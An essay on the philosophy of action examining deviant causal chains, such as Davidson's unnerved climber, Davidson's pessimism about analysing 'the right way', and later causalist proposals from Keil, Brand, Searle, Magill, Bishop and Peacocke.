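# Deviant causal chains: Davidson's pessimism and the teleological and Anscombean case against the causal theory of action

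## The question to be judged: when a reason causes a movement but is not why it was made

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. If someone tickles a sleeper and her arm goes up, that happens to her, but if she raises her arm to stop a taxi, she does something and can usually say why. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over when we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widely accepted answer is a causal history, and this view is called the causal theory of action, or causalism. On this view, a person acts for a reason when her attitudes, typically a desire and a belief, both justify a movement and cause it, and to explain the action by its reason is to give a causal explanation. Anti-causalists deny that such explanations are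 causal.

In a deviant causal chain, a person's attitudes cause the movement or result that those attitudes favour, but the person does not bring it about intentionally. For example, someone's wish for something can make them shake, and the shaking can bring it about. Philosophers have been inventing such cases since the 1960s, and they still disagree about how seriously these cases threaten the causal theory of action.

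### Davidson's challenge

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gave causalism its modern form. Many philosophers of the time, most of them influenced by Wittgenstein, held instead that to give someone's reason is to redescribe what he did so that its point becomes clear, and that causes have no part in this. A. I. Melden discussed a motorist who raises his arm. Once we know that the motorist is signalling a turn, we understand the arm-raising without any mention of a cause. Melden also argued that reasons could not be causes. David Hume had taught that a cause and its effect are logically independent, but nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants or intends to signal one.

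Davidson replied to that last argument that logical ties hold between descriptions of events, and that two events can be cause and effect however we describe them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn and the exposure to the sun are still separate things.

Davidson conceded that a reason redescribes an action by showing that there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view and by placing it in a larger pattern. But suppose a motorist is nearing his turn, knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. He may still have raised it to wave at a friend. The circumstances give him a reason to signal, but they do not make it the reason he raised his arm.

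A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Davidson's example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercising would make him lose it. All of this could be true of someone who exercises purely for the company. Davidson held that for the man to exercise because he wants to lose weight, the want and the belief must cause him to exercise.

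The point is easier to see when an agent has two reasons for the same action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to see Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Each want, together with its belief, justifies the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Something else must separate the two pairs, and the causalist proposes that only the first caused the trip. In an example of Davidson's, someone who poisons Charles wants to spare him pain and also wants him out of the way. The question of which motive was at work has an answer, and the poisoner may be sincerely mistaken about it.

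In what is now called Davidson's challenge, Davidson asks anyone who denies that reasons are causes to say, without appealing to causes, what distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the reasons he merely had. He argued that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", only a causal scheme promises an account of the connection between reasons and actions. A satisfactory alternative would therefore defeat his argument, though it would not show that causalism is false. Capraru, himself a causalist, believes that the anti-causalists Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have already produced one. He instead defends causalism by arguing that people very often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not help cause what they did.

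### The theory as three conditions

Suppose I flip a switch, turn on the light, and alert a prowler I don't know is there. On Davidson's view I have done one thing, which can be described in several ways. My wanting to turn on the light explains why I flipped the switch but not why I alerted the prowler, even though these were the same action. So a reason explains an action only under a description. An action is also intentional only under a description, so I turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally.

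With that in hand, the causal theory comes to this. A person makes a movement, under a given description, for a reason only if:

1. *Attitudes.* She has a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, and believes that her movement, so described, is of that kind.
2. *Rationalizing.* Those attitudes rationalize the movement, which is to say that they make it reasonable in the light of her own desires and beliefs.
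3. *Causing.* Those attitudes cause the movement.

"Favourable attitude" (Davidson's phrase is "pro attitude") covers nearly anything that can draw a person to an action, including duties, tastes, principles and passing whims. It also takes little for such an attitude to rationalize an action. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who never thinks it worth doing, even when he gives in. His yen still rationalizes the drinking.

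The words "only if" make Davidson's conditions necessary, but leave open whether something could meet all three without being an action done for that reason. In a footnote he warned that he did not take them to be jointly sufficient. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains that to turn them into a full account of acting intentionally, the third condition would have to require that the attitudes cause the movement *in the right way*. This phrase is a placeholder for whatever separates ordinary from deviant causing. A reductive causalist, who hopes to say what acting for a reason is wholly in terms of mental states and what they cause, has to replace it with an account of that difference.

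### The climber who is unnerved by his own wish

A case in Davidson's 1973 essay "Freedom to Act" shows why the words are needed. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and knowledge unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

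The climber meets all three conditions. He wants to rid himself of the weight and believes that loosening his hold would do it, so the first holds. Judged only by that want and belief, loosening his hold is reasonable, so the second holds. The want and belief also caused his hold to loosen, so the third holds. Yet he did not drop his companion for a reason, because his hand gave way, which was not something he did.

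A second climber has the same want and the same belief, but he thinks it over and lets go. In both men the attitudes are present, favour the movement and cause it. "He loosened his hold because he wanted to be rid of the weight" is true of both, but it gives only the second man's reason. This is awkward for the argument from Davidson's challenge, which introduced causation to account for the "because" in "he did it because he had this reason". Causation distinguished Larry's haircut from his cream soda, but it does not distinguish the climber who lets go from the one who loses his grip, since both meet the three conditions.

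### The gunman and the driver

Two other cases are usually discussed alongside the climber's, and they differ from it in an important way. In one, devised by Daniel Bennett and retold by Davidson, a man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him. The shot misses by a long way but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The other case is Roderick Chisholm's. In the version Keil gives in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, a reckless driver runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle he wanted to kill.

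The gunman meets the three conditions under the description "killing the victim". He wanted the man dead, he believed that what he was doing would kill him, and these attitudes caused what he did, which, by way of the pigs, was a killing. Most people are reluctant to say that he killed the man intentionally, but they need not say that he did it *unintentionally* either. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Action* (2002), discusses a version with a swarm of hornets instead of pigs and finds both adverbs doubtful. The driver is a little harder to classify. Keil counts him among the agents whose attitudes cause and rationalize a bodily movement, which requires that the wish to kill played some part in his driving. If he had driven recklessly only because he was late for dinner, he would have killed his uncle by coincidence, and the third condition would exclude the case by itself.

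Still, the gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his victim, and the driver was driving. Things went astray afterwards, between what they did and the resulting death. In the climber's case there is no earlier successful action, since loosening one's grip out of nervousness is not intentional under any description. Keil marks the contrast with John Bishop's terms. In *basic deviance* the fault lies between the attitudes and the bodily movement, so no intentional action occurs. In *non-basic deviance* the person acts intentionally and the fault lies between that action and its further result. Davidson (internal and external) and Alfred Mele (primary and secondary) use similar but not exactly equivalent labels.

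Whether the deviation happens inside or outside the body does not settle which kind of case it is. Ralf Stoecker, whom Keil cites, describes a man who tries to cure his nausea with an injection. The substance is useless, but he handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. All of this happens inside his body, yet the case is like that of the pigs, because he gave himself the injection intentionally and the cure came about in a way he had not foreseen.

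The two kinds of deviance also threaten different claims. If a causalist is trying to say what it is to do a particular thing intentionally, such as killing a man, the climber and the gunman are both counterexamples, since each meets the conditions for having intentionally done something that he did not do intentionally. If the causalist only wants to say what it is to act intentionally at all, the gunman is not a counterexample, because he did act intentionally, as the conditions imply. The climber still is, which is why he gets so much of the attention.

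### Why an intention does not help

Desires and beliefs may be too weak a starting point, since people can want something for years without acting on it. Michael Bratman argued that intentions play a different role from desires. If I want clean teeth and believe that this takes a trip to the dentist, I still won't go until I intend to. Davidson also came to think that intending was a state in its own right. So perhaps the problem in the climber's case is just that he never formed an intention, and the theory should require that the movement be caused by an intention to make it.

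Keil points out that the problem returns if we rewrite the story so that the climber first forms the intention to let go at that moment and then loses control of his hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case, in which a waiter intends to startle his irascible boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The prospect of doing so unsettles him so badly that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over. His intention caused him to knock over the glasses, but he did not do it intentionally.

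Davidson had already answered a similar proposal, that the climber's want and belief must first cause him to want to loosen his hold. We would then have to ask how they caused this second want and how it caused the loosening, and either step could go wrong. If the extra link is an intention, the account needs "in the right way" twice, once for the step from reasons to intention and once for the step from intention to movement. Causalists have proposed many ways of explaining the phrase, most often by requiring that the intention continue to guide the movement, but none has won general agreement.

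### Two judgements

Cases like these call for two separate judgements. The first is whether this person made this movement for this reason. In the climber's case this is settled by stipulation, since we are told that the man never chose to let go. In real life, an onlooker would only see a hand open and a man fall, and might learn later that the survivor had wished to be rid of him. The survivor's own word carries some weight, since people normally know their reasons without needing evidence, but the case of the poisoner of Charles suggests that it isn't conclusive. Checking that the wish existed, favoured the movement and caused it would not settle the question either, because all three are true whether he let go on purpose or lost his grip.

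The other question is what the case shows about the causal theory. The climber's attitudes favoured his movement and caused it, yet he did not act for a reason. The case therefore refutes the claim that such attitudes are enough to make a movement an action done for that reason. It does not affect the claim that whenever people do act for reasons, their reasons cause what they do, because a counterexample to that would have to be someone who acted for a reason that was not a cause. Whether the causalist can accept this result depends on whether he was offering an analysis of acting for a reason.

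Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees about the climber but not about what follows from his case. Davidson concluded that the causal theory is true but that nobody can analyse "the right way". His pessimism about an analysis was connected to his doubts about strict laws of the mind. Wilson and Sehon hold that the unnerved climber did not direct his movement at a goal, and that explaining behaviour by its goal is not citing a cause of it. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that causalists mistake the form of action when they treat it as a movement plus a separate mental cause. On their view, the agent's practical knowledge, her knowledge without observation of what she is doing, makes a movement an intentional action.

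## What Davidson gave up and what he kept

When Davidson first defended causalism, he expected that someone would eventually say what "the right way" was. In the introduction to his collected essays, he recalls an "optimistic footnote" in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that anticipated a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action without providing one. The reprinted footnote expresses no such hope and cites "Freedom to Act" (1973), where he gave it up. In a footnote to "Intending" (1978), he says that when he wrote the 1963 essay he believed the right way could be characterized in non-circular terms.

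Davidson never gave up the claim that reasons cause actions. Whether that claim fits with his pessimism about analyzing the "right way" for reasons to cause actions depends on why he thought the analysis impossible. He had more than one argument for this, and some are better than others.

### What a person can do

"Freedom to Act" is mostly about free will, and the climber appears only near the end. G. E. Moore had proposed that a person can do whatever he would do if he chose to. Davidson thought many of J. L. Austin's reasons for attacking this proposal were bad, but he took seriously Chisholm's objection that a man who would do something if he chose to still cannot do it if he is unable to choose it. So the "if" clause must not name anything the agent might be unable to do, which excludes choosing and trying. It can name desires and beliefs, because coming to have them is not something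 a person does.

Davidson therefore tried taking "she can do it intentionally" to mean that if a person has desires and beliefs that rationalize doing something, she does it. This works only if such desires and beliefs always lead to the action. If they did, we would have an account of freedom, a causal analysis of intentional action and a law of human behaviour. He held that the three succeed or fail together, and he thought that they fail, at least if we insist on an analysis that begs no questions, or on a law without "generous caveats and ceteris paribus clauses" (clauses that say "other things being equal").

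Davidson went through three recent attempts, by the philosophers Paul Churchland, Alvin Goldman and David Armstrong. Churchland had proposed a law on which someone does x if he wants some end, thinks doing x is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and knows how to do x and can. Davidson replied that a man might meet all these conditions but never put the want and the belief together, so it never strikes him that x is worth doing. He also distrusted the word "overriding", since it is unclear how to show that a want overrides the others except by the fact that it does. Goldman had proposed that, in standard conditions, anyone who wants to perform a simple action of some type will perform one. Davidson answered that the person may not and, worse, that the want may cause him to do something of that type unintentionally.

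### Why the climber is harder than the gunman

Davidson thought Armstrong came closest to seeing the difficulty. Armstrong asked what we must add to "he tried to do it" to get "he did it intentionally". The case of the gunman and the pigs shows that it is not enough for the trying to cause the result. Armstrong added that the events must roughly follow the pattern of the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and that the bullet would enter the victim's body and kill him. The pigs were not part of this reasoning. Davidson was not sure whether the proposal could deal with every such case.

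Davidson called the problem of "nonstandard or lunatic internal causal chains" insurmountable. Armstrong's remedy does not carry over to it. The gunman's reasoning contains a series of steps from the trigger to the death, so we can compare it with what happened and look for a mismatch. The climber's reasoning, if he did any, contains nothing about how his wish will get his fingers to open, because people do not usually plan how their own reasons will move them. Stoecker observes, in a passage that Keil quotes, that the climber had no expectations about what would loosen his grip, and so had no false ones.

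Requiring that the climber's wish and belief cause the loosening through a course of practical reasoning would still leave us asking how reasoning must cause a movement for the person to have acted on it. Adding a want or intention in between doesn't help, as the previous section explained, because the same question arises on each side of the new link. Davidson therefore despaired of spelling out "the way in which attitudes must cause actions" if the attitudes are to rationalize the actions.

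The failures so far are a reason to expect the next attempt to fail too, but someone cleverer might still succeed.

### The completed analysis as a law

Davidson went on to argue that the analysis cannot be completed. He compresses the argument into barely a page. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Begin with the claim that whenever a man has beliefs and desires that rationalize an action of some type, he intentionally performs an action of that type. This is false, because people often fail to act on their reasons.
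2. Add that the beliefs and desires cause him to perform it. This is better, but the climber is a counterexample.
3. Now suppose that someone adds further conditions that exclude every wrong causal chain. We would no longer need the word "cause". We could just say that, given these conditions, there is always an intentional action of this type. That would be a law.
4. The law must state its conditions either in mental terms, such as "belief" and "desire", or in physical or behavioural terms.
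5. If the terms are mental, the law will look like part of what we mean by "intentional action". And once we try to get rid of question-begging words like "overriding", we are pushed towards physical terms.
6. If the terms are physical, the law is a real empirical discovery about how physical conditions go with intentional actions. But there are no strict laws of that kind.

Hence nobody can complete the analysis. Davidson calls our unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance" because, on his view, we speak of causes when we don't know the law. When we see a rock break a window, we say that it did, though few of us could state a law about which blows break which windows.

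The last step rests on the thesis that Davidson called the anomalism of the mental, and he defended it elsewhere.

### Why there are no strict laws about the mind

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson calls a law strict if it is as precise and free of exceptions as a law can be. He thought a law could be strict only if it took its concepts from a comprehensive, closed theory, one that covers everything that affects the events it describes. He expected physics to become such a theory. Many things that affect people's minds are not themselves mental, so there can be no strict laws connecting mental states, such as beliefs and desires, with one another. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* notes, he also rejected strict laws connecting mental states with physical ones.

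Davidson had a separate argument about how we decide what someone believes or wants. Suppose we try to say, without using any mental words, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. Perhaps it is for him to make the sound "Yes" when someone near him makes the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, made his sound intentionally and meant it as an answer. However we patch the account, we need another condition that mentions the mental. Davidson took this to show that we cannot assign beliefs one at a time. We have to fit each belief to the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions by looking for a pattern in which he is largely consistent and reasonable. If we can't find one, we can't credit him with beliefs and desires at all.

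Physics has principles with a similar role. We could hardly make sense of length unless "longer than" were transitive, so that if rod A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would question our test of length or whether the rods were rigid. But no principle of physics requires us to describe things so that they come out reasonable. As evidence accumulates, we adjust our account of a person's mind to keep him intelligible, while we adjust our physical theory by quite different standards. Davidson concluded that no generalization linking the mental and the physical could be strict.

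He had come to think about this partly through experiments. With Merrill Carlsmith, he asked people to choose between every two items in a small set of alternatives, and repeated the choices over several sessions. The alternatives were complicated enough that nobody could remember earlier choices, and nobody learned their winnings until the end. At first people were sometimes inconsistent, choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, but after six sessions everyone was nearly perfectly consistent. Davidson then pooled all of a person's choices and took the alternative she had picked more often in each pair as the one she really preferred. Counted this way, there had been almost no inconsistency from the start. He could not construct a formal theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

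He concluded that when we find someone's choices inconsistent, we readily write off the odd ones as slips, because we can't make good sense of a preference that doesn't fit with others. The experiment partly supports this, since it shows how easily one can read a consistent pattern into choices, but it doesn't show that one must. A psychologist might answer that the subjects had consistent preferences and made mistakes in expressing them. Davidson himself wrote that nothing he could say about the irreducibility of the mental "deserves to be called a proof", and his argument that the analysis is impossible can be no stronger than that.

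### A reason is a "rational cause"

In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson said he thought we could not give sufficient conditions for intentional action "using only such concepts as those of belief, desire and cause". His example was a changed version of the Oedipus story. Oedipus is hurrying along the road, intent on killing his father, when a surly old man blocks his way. Oedipus kills him to get on with the main job. The old man is his father. Oedipus's desire to kill his father caused him to do so, but he did not kill his father intentionally.

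Davidson's explanation here differs a little from the one in "Freedom to Act". A desire and a belief explain an action only if they cause it in the right way, and he suggested that the right way might be through reasoning that "meets standards of rationality". To describe that process, we would have to say how a person reaches a decision when her evidence and her desires conflict. Davidson doubted that anyone could do this. Anyone who did would need notions like evidence and good reasons for believing, which go beyond the belief, desire and cause with which the analysis began.

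He added that the same obstacle keeps us from finding serious laws about action. We must be able to tell in advance whether a serious law's conditions hold. With the law of falling bodies, for example, we can check whether there is a vacuum. The truism that a man who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one, given the chance and no overriding desire, is not a serious law, because we can't tell beforehand whether another desire will override.

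Davidson uses the phrase "in the right way" again in "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976). Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who also thought of reasons as causes, had suggested that explaining an action by a reason relies on a general law about what rational people do. In Davidson's example, Dora gets on the fun wheel because she wants a ride. Hempel would add that Dora is rational, and that rational people with such a want and belief get on. Davidson objected that irrational people act for reasons too, and that the most rational person often acts for poor ones. So knowing that Dora is a rational person would not help. We would need a test of when *these* desires and beliefs will result, in the right way, in *this* action, and he saw little chance of giving such a test any content we could check.

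### What he kept

Davidson still held that reasons are causes, because he had never thought that a causal claim depends on a law stated in the same words. Suppose that a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Then the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. He held that if one event causes another, some strict law must cover the two under some description, but that we need not know which law or which description. When a want causes a movement, the covering law will be physical.

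It follows that the onset of the want must have a physical description, and so is a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It holds that all events are physical, but that they fall under no strict laws when we describe them as mental. He added that this is compatible with the claim that events exactly alike physically cannot differ mentally. If that claim is true, there must be a physical difference somewhere between the climber who lets go and the one who loses his grip. On Davidson's view, we lack a general physical formula that would distinguish the two cases in every such pair as a matter of law.

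He also kept the claim he had set out to defend in "Freedom to Act", that "freedom to act is a causal power of the agent", although we cannot define it. His paper on Hempel offers a comparison with solubility. If we say that a sugar lump dissolved because it was soluble, we haven't said much, but we have said that something about the lump causes it to dissolve in certain conditions. We can know this without knowing what that something is. In the same way, we can say that Dora's desire was a causal factor in what she did without being able to say how it worked.

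Davidson also kept an economical account of what exists. In "Intending" he called his account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory", since it still contained the words "in the right way". But he pointed out that we can describe someone who acts with an intention by mentioning only her desires or other favourable attitudes, her beliefs, her actions and the relations between them, without adding a mysterious act of willing. He called this reduction "not definitional but ontological", meaning that it leaves the concept undefined but adds nothing strange to the world. He thought this was enough to explain how there can be autonomous action in a world of causes.

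Someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever doing anything about it, so an intention can exist without an action. Davidson concluded that intending is a state of its own and that it is probably present when people act as well. He tried to place it among actions, beliefs and favourable attitudes, to avoid adding a new kind of thing. But he admitted that this conclusion partly undermined his earlier view, on which "the intention with which" someone acted does not refer to a state.

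Davidson's remaining claim is true, but it does not fully explain the "because" that he had challenged his opponents to explain. Speaks, in his lecture notes, asks whether leaving "the right way" unexplained leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as theirs. Davidson's is somewhat better off, since we understand causation from other contexts and his opponents' "because" had no such support. But the climber's attitudes cause him to let go whether he does so intentionally or from nerves. Wilson and Sehon take this as a hint that the rest of the "because" is not causal.

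### Keil's defence of "defeatism"

Keil calls Davidson's position defeatism and defends it, partly on grounds that have little to do with strict laws. He starts from the fact that hardly anything happens exactly as we planned. Plans, like novels, leave details unspecified. If Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about whether she has one, whereas any real person either has a mole there or doesn't. Whatever happens will fill in the details a plan leaves open, one way or another. Keil quotes a similar remark Davidson made in 1985, that however detailed an intention is, there are endless ways of realizing it that the agent would not want.

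This makes it hard to say what a deviant chain deviates from. It can't deviate from nature, because nature has no right and wrong ways of bringing things about. It doesn't exactly deviate from the gunman's plan either, because he never thought about wild pigs, so his plan didn't rule them out. At most, he assumed that things would go normally.

Keil answers that a deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as he can specify it *afterwards*. Before firing, the gunman could only have said that the killing would be intentional if everything went normally. Afterwards he can say that it was not intentional, because of the pigs. Keil insists that in saying this the gunman specifies his intention further without revising it. He did want the man dead and would be lying if he now denied it.

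Keil thinks this is a problem for causalists, because the attitudes they appeal to must exist in time to cause the movement. In his view those attitudes are too unspecific to exclude the pigs. The gunman could exclude them only by a judgement made afterwards, which was too late to cause anything. So the judgement we rely on to tell whether the chain was deviant is not among the causes of the action.

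Keil considers a gunman whose bullet bounces off a rock before hitting the victim in the head, where nobody ever finds out about the rock. He replies that his account is about what makes a chain deviant, which people may fail to discover. A more serious worry is that the gunman can now say whatever he likes. If nothing in his earlier state of mind excluded the pigs, he may simply have changed his mind since. Keil answers with a test borrowed from Christoph Lumer, which is whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way had he known about the complication beforehand. If a footballer's shot goes in after the goalkeeper gets a touch on it, the footballer scored intentionally, because he would have taken the same shot had he known. Keil adds that the agent's state of mind when he was deliberating already settled what he would have answered if someone who knew the future had asked him.

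That last move gives back much of what Keil had taken from the causalist. If the gunman's earlier state of mind already settled what he would have said about the pigs, then the difference between a deviant and an ordinary chain was there before he fired. A causalist could require that the way things turned out be one the agent was already disposed to accept. This disposition need not have caused the movement, since it is used only to sort the outcomes. Keil could rightly reply that a theory that uses it goes beyond the beliefs and desires that did the causing. But admitting this is a much smaller concession than accepting that the matter is settled only afterwards.

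The test borrowed from Lumer also has trouble with a case that Keil himself uses. A woman who wants to die takes pills, ties a rope around her neck and jumps from a bridge with a loaded pistol in her hand. She accidentally shoots through the rope, falls into icy water, is barely saved from drowning, vomits up the pills, and dies of pneumonia three days later. Keil says that accepting this death with a shrug would only cover up the fact that she had not intended what happened. But if she wanted to die no matter how, she might well have done the same had she known what would happen. Lumer's test would then seem to make her death by pneumonia intentional.

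The proposal also fits the gunman better than the climber. Unlike most writers on the subject, Keil thinks cases like the gunman's are the harder ones, at least for anyone who hopes to explain deviance physiologically. The gunman can fill in a gap in his plan afterwards. The climber, as Davidson tells the story, had no plan to drop anyone. He would say afterwards that he never let go, not that he hadn't meant to let go in that way. Even if he wholeheartedly accepted the result, his hand would still have slipped.

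### Would a looser account do?

Davidson assumes that if we could exclude every wrong chain, we could replace talk of causes with a law saying when intentional actions will occur. But an analysis of intentional action only has to say which of the movements that do occur are intentional. An analysis of sunburn works the same way. Someone who burns her hand on a car seat heated by the sun has a burn that the sun caused, but she doesn't have a sunburn. To exclude her case, we say that the sun's radiation must burn the skin directly. This specifies the right causal route without eliminating the notion of cause, and we still can't predict who will get burnt. A causalist could hope to say, similarly, that a movement is intentional when attitudes cause it by a route of a specified kind. This would not be a law about what people with those attitudes will do.

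Davidson can reply with a different argument, about how we are to describe the route. If we describe it in physical terms, and mean the account to hold without exception, we tie a mental notion strictly to a physical one, which the anomalism of the mental forbids. If we describe it in mental terms, we need to talk about deciding and good reasons, which according to "Psychology as Philosophy" go beyond the notions we started with. So his case rests on the standard of good reasoning that he finds in "the right way", and it would lose little if he dropped the claim that a finished analysis would be a predictive law.

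Neither half of this reply rules out an account that is informative but rough. Davidson's verdict in "Freedom to Act" was about analyses that beg no questions and laws without caveats, and he had no objection to rough generalizations. In "Mental Events" he says that if events of some mental sort have usually accompanied events of some physical sort, we often have good reason to expect the same in the next case, and that we rely on such generalizations in everyday life. A physiologist who found that deliberate movements nearly always come about by one kind of neural process would not be contradicting him. Neither would a philosopher who explained the right way in terms of control or guidance, though her account would be circular if she could explain those only by saying that the agent acts intentionally.

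So a causalist may give up on a strict account of action, and a rough one may still be worth looking for, provided it is vague only where our ordinary judgement is vague. Nobody knows how far the goalkeeper must deflect the ball before the footballer no longer scores intentionally, so an account can leave that vague. But the climber is not a borderline case. Everyone agrees that he didn't let go for a reason, and an account that can't distinguish him from a man who did let go for a reason has failed, however many caveats it includes.

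## Testing a proposed account of "the right way"

Other causalists did not share Davidson's despair. Since 1970 they have proposed conditions to replace the words "in the right way", and critics have looked for a counterexample to each. We can judge any proposal by asking three questions.

1. *Does it exclude the climber?* It should also exclude the climber who first forms the intention to let go, and the one whose nerve fails at the very moment he was about to open his hand.
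2. *Does it admit ordinary actions?* People act quickly, from habit, under stress and without much thought. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, describes someone who means to do step exercises at the foot of the stairs, starts thinking about something else, and ends up halfway to the top. She never planned to climb the stairs, but her steps were not involuntary.
3. *Does it manage this without relying on the notion it is supposed to explain?* John Bishop, in his book *Natural Agency* (1989), held that a causal analysis of action must avoid "any reference to actions, agent-causation, exercises of control, and the like". Agent-causation is causing by a person, as opposed to causing by events that happen in her.

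Bishop's constraint is easy to break. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, suggests that in every deviant case the agent lacks the control that acting intentionally requires. This is true of the climber, but a man who controls the opening of his hand is already acting, so as an analysis this would get us no further than "in the right way" did. A causalist may still appeal to control but has to explain it, as we can explain in terms of causes how a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The constraint applies only to causalists who want a reduction, and Barry argues that a causalist need not want one.

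In 1968 Jerome Shaffer proposed that where an end can only be reached by some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if she also brings about the means intentionally. This gives the right result for the reckless driver, who did not kill his uncle intentionally because he did not run over the pedestrian intentionally. But the condition itself contains the word "intentionally", which breaks the constraint, so it can only move the question back to whatever the person did first. It does not settle the climber's case, because he did not loosen his hold by doing something else.

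### Leaving the matter to science

In 1970 Goldman asked about the characteristic way in which wants and beliefs cause intentional action. He replied that a complete answer would need a great deal of neurophysiology, and that it is unfair to demand this of a philosophical analysis. Philosophers call this strategy Gricean deference, after Paul Grice, who held that perceiving something involves a certain causal connection with it and left the details to specialists. Armstrong defended the strategy by comparing us to a computer. If its insides were disorganized, it might still print the right answer, but not as a result of standard computing practices. We too have internal mechanisms that may malfunction.

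Keil objects that the climber's powers of reasoning did not malfunction, since they worked as they should until he finished deliberating. He also compares deviant chains with the side effects of a medicine. A side effect differs from the main effect only in being unwanted, and no chemist could find that difference in the drug. Physiologists could not start looking for what deviant chains have in common until someone had sorted them from ordinary ones, which requires words like "intentional". They might then find only a long list of unrelated processes.

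Having to sort the cases first is not a serious objection to the proposal. Doctors grouped patients by their symptoms long before anyone found the bacterium responsible, and finding it explained the symptoms and corrected some of the diagnoses. Physiologists might likewise discover that deliberate movements have something in common that the climber's lacked. Until they do, we have no condition to test or to apply to a new case, and the proposal satisfies Bishop's constraint only because it leaves "the right way" unspecified.

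### Closing the gap

In the climber's case, nervousness comes between the wish and the movement. Myles Brand proposed in 1984 that the mental cause must bring about the beginning of the physiological chain with no intervening events, which he called "proximate causation".

The condition excludes the climber, but it also seems to exclude nearly everyone else, including someone who decides to get out of bed and intentionally gets up a moment later. Bishop doubted that the notion of an immediate cause makes sense. If causal processes are continuous, asking for the cause immediately before an effect is like asking for the point immediately before another on a line, which doesn't exist because there is always a third point between any two.

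Dorothy Mitchell made a similar proposal about timing. On her account, the intention that causes an action occurs almost together with it, which leaves no time for nerves to interfere. Bishop replied that such an intention might still, "at the very last minute", cause the agent to move involuntarily just as she intended. Magill objects instead that we think of a reason as something that recommends an action, and a state that sets off the movement before the agent can think comes too late to recommend anything.

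Magill's own repair starts from the observation that the climber is unnerved because he is *aware* of what he is thinking of doing. Magill therefore argues that the right kind of cause must be a mechanism that responds to the agent's attitudes but whose working she is not directly aware of, and so cannot be unnerved by. This excludes the climber's case, since his hand opened by a route that bypassed the mechanism, but it leaves room for the absent-minded woman on the stairs, because habit can train the mechanism. But a neuroscientist might set off the mechanism himself when he detects a suitable desire and belief. Magill answers that if the mechanism would not otherwise have responded, the neuroscientist has cut the movement off from the agent's training and character, and we had better call the result "quasi-acting". The name is reasonable, but the need for a new word suggests that the mechanism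 does not by itself determine whether someone acts.

John Searle required in 1983 that the intention keep working throughout the action, and that it do so by virtue of its content, meaning what the agent intends to do. Keil points out that a gunman's intention can't keep working on a bullet once it has left the gun. If Searle meant that the agent must stay in control of what follows, he was using the notion that Bishop's constraint forbids. The requirement is more plausible when applied only to the movement itself, but it doesn't clearly exclude a climber who intends to let go. His intention may persist while his hand shakes, and his hand shakes because it is an intention to drop a man. So the content must determine which movement occurs, not just have some effect.

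### Would a different intention have produced a different movement?

If the climber had been unnerved by a plan to let out exactly one metre of rope, his hand would still have gone limp. In ordinary action the movement follows the intention, so if he had calmly meant to let out one metre, about one metre would have gone out. Bishop and Christopher Peacocke, who published his version in 1979, each built a condition on this difference. They required the process leading from intention to movement to be *sensitive* to the content of the intention, meaning that, over some range of contents, if the agent had intended a different movement, that movement would have occurred.

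The sensitivity condition excludes the climber, and it refers only to intentions, movements and what would have happened. Keil rejects it for two reasons. First, Davidson took causation to hold between events however we describe them, whereas sensitivity depends on what an intention is an intention *to do*. But this only shows that a causalist who adopts the condition must add something to Davidson's view of causation. Second, Keil objects that an agent who is deliberating can't know what would have happened if she had intended something else. But the condition is meant to state what makes her movement an action, and she needn't be able to check this, just as she needn't know which nerves control her arm.

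The range of contents is a more serious difficulty. A paralysed man who can still move one finger in one direction moves it intentionally, even though almost any other intention to move would have had no effect. We therefore have to limit the range to movements he is able to make. If "able to make" means "able to make intentionally", the condition violates Bishop's constraint. If it means that his intentions usually cause such movements, the condition satisfies the constraint, but "usually" is somewhat vague.

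### The second agent

Peacocke himself described the hardest case for sensitivity. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain, then stimulates the nerves to her muscles so that her body moves as she intended. If she had intended something else, he would have stimulated other nerves, so the movement is fully sensitive to her intention. Yet Peacocke judged that the movement is not her action, because a person must originate what she does. He therefore also required that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions.

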